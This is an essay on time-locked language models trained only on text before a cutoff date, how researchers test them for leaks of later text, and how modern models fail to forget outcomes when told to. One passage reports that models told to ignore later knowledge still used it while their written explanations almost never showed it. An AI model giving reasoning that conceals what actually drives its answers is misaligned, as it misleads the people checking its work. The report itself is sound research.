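People who bet have to say exactly what they expect. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper, after inflation, ten years later. The terms show what each man predicted, but not how confident he was. Share prices are a kind of collective bet. Kodak's market value of more than $26 billion in 1996 suggests that investors did not expect film to collapse soon, though the price also reflected their views of Kodak's other businesses.

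Minutes and reports can preserve disagreement, as the two statements against the hydrogen bomb did in 1949. Such records often leave out how people reached their conclusions, and their writers may have a hostile reader in mind. People are also more likely to keep a memo that turned out to be right.

Statistical agencies revise their estimates of growth and employment, sometimes for years, so a historian who looks up the figures for 2008 today may see more accurate numbers than officials had at the time. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) avoided this problem in tests of language models by using archived US data as the agencies first published them.

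### How time-locked models work

A time-locked model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. That text doesn't reveal what happened next, so in principle the model could give foresight judgements on questions that nobody asked at the time. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who built the time-locked model Ranke-4B, argue in *History LLMs* that no instruction can fully remove hindsight from a modern model, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot forget the war that followed.

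The table compares three such models. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a word or part of a word.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Separate versions for 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |

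The details of Ranke-4B come from a summary on daily.dev. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the second model, and *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes the third.

Training a language model only on texts from the period starts with old books, newspapers and patents, which software has to convert from scanned pages into text. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on raw conversions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, although simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Newer AI systems read the scans more accurately but sometimes insert modern facts, so the model may learn things that people at the time didn't know.

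The model must then learn to answer questions, but the usual training examples are modern. Talkie's developers used etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but also had a modern model, Claude, grade its answers. An earlier version answered in lists, like a website, after this training. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, whose training answers could contain only words from a source passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of common words such as "the".

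### Testing for leaks of later text

Keeping out later text is hard because old books often have new introductions and catalogues contain mistakes. In a 2025 forum exchange with vintermann about this risk for Ranke-4B, DGoettlich explains that the team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when a document has several. Talkie's developers built a filter for anachronisms, but Talkie still contains information about Roosevelt's New Deal, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

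One test for leakage is to ask a model about events after its cutoff. Luo and colleagues asked several models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. By their more lenient standard, Talkie's chat version gave correct information about 53.3 per cent of the events before its cutoff and 0.9 per cent of those after it. The better-informed versions of TypewriterLM did so for about 20 per cent of earlier events and under 1 per cent of later ones. These low rates after the cutoff are limited evidence against leakage, because a model that can't recall most events from its own period may also fail to recall later ones that were in its training data. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library had catalogued by the year of their first issue.

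Another test measures surprise. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and the less probable the text, the higher the score:

Surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

If a model gives a 100-byte sentence a probability of 1 in 2⁸⁰, its surprise score is 0.8 bits per byte. Luo and colleagues found that time-locked models' scores rose for events around and after their cutoffs, while a modern model's stayed roughly flat. Levine and colleagues saw a similar rise when they tested Talkie on nearly 5,000 events from the New York Times, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s. Some of this rise may reflect vocabulary, because the descriptions are in modern English and date from long after 1930.

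A Chinese model shows a more serious weakness in the test. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on Chinese texts written before 1840, most of which carry no dates. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. After Liu rebuilt the collection, the ratio of the new model's surprise to a modern model's was 38 per cent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820.

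But the rise began before 1840, because most of the court chronicles in the training text end in 1820. When Liu added later chronicles to a smaller model, the increase shrank from 33 to 16 per cent. The test also missed later text that Liu knew was there, including 2,741 notes by the 1924 editor of a medical book. The surprise score therefore depends heavily on how much of a model's training text covers the subject. A high score for an invention might mean that nobody expected it, or only that the training text contains little about the field.

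### How well the models represent their period

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions from 187 English-language texts, covering 1831 to 1930. One test compared the probabilities that models assigned to several possible answers. Talkie did best, giving the authentic answer the highest probability on 39.5 per cent of the questions about missing text, against 10.8 per cent for a much larger modern model, Qwen 2.5 72B.

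They also let models answer freely, and the modern ones were far ahead. Scores are out of 100.

| Task | Talkie | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in period texts | 6.3 | 91.0 |
| Writing a passage or line of dialogue to fit a period source | 32.9 | 71.7 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 22.6 | 92.3 |

Talkie has trouble following complicated instructions, which probably lowered its scores. The modern models tend to exaggerate period style, adding "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have used them and making female characters too pious. Authentic answers average 90 on the writing task, so even the best models produce recognisable imitations.

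Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may be modern models that reflect on their own anachronisms. Such a model could work for a classroom conversation, but it would still have hindsight, just as an actor can convincingly play a diplomat of 1913 while knowing that war is coming. Only 62 of the 866 test questions check whether a model declines to answer when the information was not available at the time, and none of the main scores measures whether a model's expectations are free of later knowledge.

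### Telling a modern model to forget

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a modern model can act as if it did not know an outcome. The researchers gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training data ended, and others afterwards. If the instruction had worked fully, the models should have done equally well on both kinds of question, but it closed only 48 per cent of the gap between them. It closed 91 per cent for questions about business and 33 per cent for those about politics.

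To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell within the training period of DeepSeek-V3.2 but not of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek's average squared error was lower (0.136 against 0.204), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions whose answers neither model could have known. Over 98 per cent of the explanations the models wrote under the instruction contained no explicit reference to later events, so someone checking them would have found almost nothing wrong.

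In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in particular quarters would exceed 2.5 per cent. The instruction clearly failed, since the model was right 98 per cent of the time for post-2010 quarters covered by its training data, but only 40 per cent for quarters after that data ended. They add that a worse score after 2010 would not have proved that the model had forgotten anything, since it could have been imitating a poor forecaster. More elaborate prompts, such as one in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), make a model state its cutoff and summarise the relevant earlier facts before it answers, but the later knowledge is still in the model.

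A date alone can bring hindsight into a forecast. Jia gave 15 models monthly economic figures with and without the date. In all six of the 2026 models, adding the date made the forecasts more pessimistic for crisis months, such as September 2008, relative to calm ones. When Jia attached a false date to the figures, the pessimism followed the false date. The three 2024 models in which Jia could measure the date's effect showed no clear sign of it.

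Removing names and dates from a text does not reliably stop a language model from identifying them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked all names, places, numbers and dates in the transcript of a company's call with investors. GPT-4o still identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018.

Christian and Mazor studied a related problem, in which models had to ignore a person's race and gender when making decisions such as loans and promotions. Asking GPT-4.1 what it would have decided without this information moved its answers further from those it gave when the information was really missing. The average difference rose from 3.85 to 9.24 on a log-odds scale. Letting the model send the case, without those details, to a fresh copy of itself worked better, because the copy could not be influenced by details it had never received. The models mostly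 accepted the copy's answer.

This self-blinding works only for information in the prompt. A fresh copy of a modern model can still name who built the first atomic bomb, because that information was in its training data. The method could work well for an invention so obscure that the training data doesn't include what became of it. Historians can do the same thing without a computer by giving a colleague the early documents and asking for a forecast before revealing the outcome.

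### Surprise at later inventions

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how surprising later inventions are to a time-locked model. Levine and colleagues propose a similar test but report no results. They ask whether such a model could arrive at inventions and discoveries made after its cutoff, and give as examples Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process used in Xerox's copiers.

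The closest existing study uses ordinary language models and recent science. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) measured how poorly five models predicted the text of more than two million papers published just after the models' training ended. This measure, perplexity, was higher on average for papers on lists of the year's breakthroughs and for papers that a panel of 11 scientists had called surprising. Replacing words with synonyms changed the scores only modestly, so they do not depend entirely on phrasing. But perplexity was only weakly related to quality. Among about 8,000 conference papers, its correlation with reviewers' ratings was as low as 0.03 for some models.

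A model can also assign a low probability to the description of an invention that was likely at the time. The text of Carlson's patent might get a low probability because it combines unusual chemical terms, even if many engineers expected someone to invent a dry copier. A fairer test would compare his patent with patents from the same year and field that came to nothing. If Talkie gave them all similar probabilities, that would suggest the printed record before 1931 gave little reason to single out xerography, though a model of Talkie's ability might miss the reasons.

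### What printed text leaves out

Conversations with time-locked models can change how people see the past. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either Talkie, a time-locked model, or GPT-5.5, and predict the moral judgements of the model they talked to. Those who talked to Talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral than people today. A similar experiment could test whether such conversations make an outcome seem less inevitable. But Yakura and colleagues warn that these conversations can't establish what people in 1930 believed.

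Talkie's training text ends in 1930 but does not all come from that year, as Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out. Its answer to a question about aircraft might combine opinions from 1890 and 1929. Almost 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, and Underwood and colleagues note that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites.

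The available cutoffs also suit the history of technology poorly. Books published before 1931 are easy to obtain because they are out of copyright in the United States, so most of the larger models have cutoffs before the atomic bomb. Luo and colleagues mention a family of much smaller models, trained on newspapers, with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963, and others for finance with cutoffs from 2000 to 2024. None of these cutoffs falls in the years when engineers built the ARPANET, the Alto and Kodak's first digital camera.

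Even a perfect model of everything in print would often lack information that the people making the decisions had. The training data for a model built from publications up to the end of 1941 would not include the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, the MAUD Committee's report or the Academy's three reports to Bush. It would also contain fewer and fewer papers on fission, because American physicists had begun to withhold them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the same gap in the journals and concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb.
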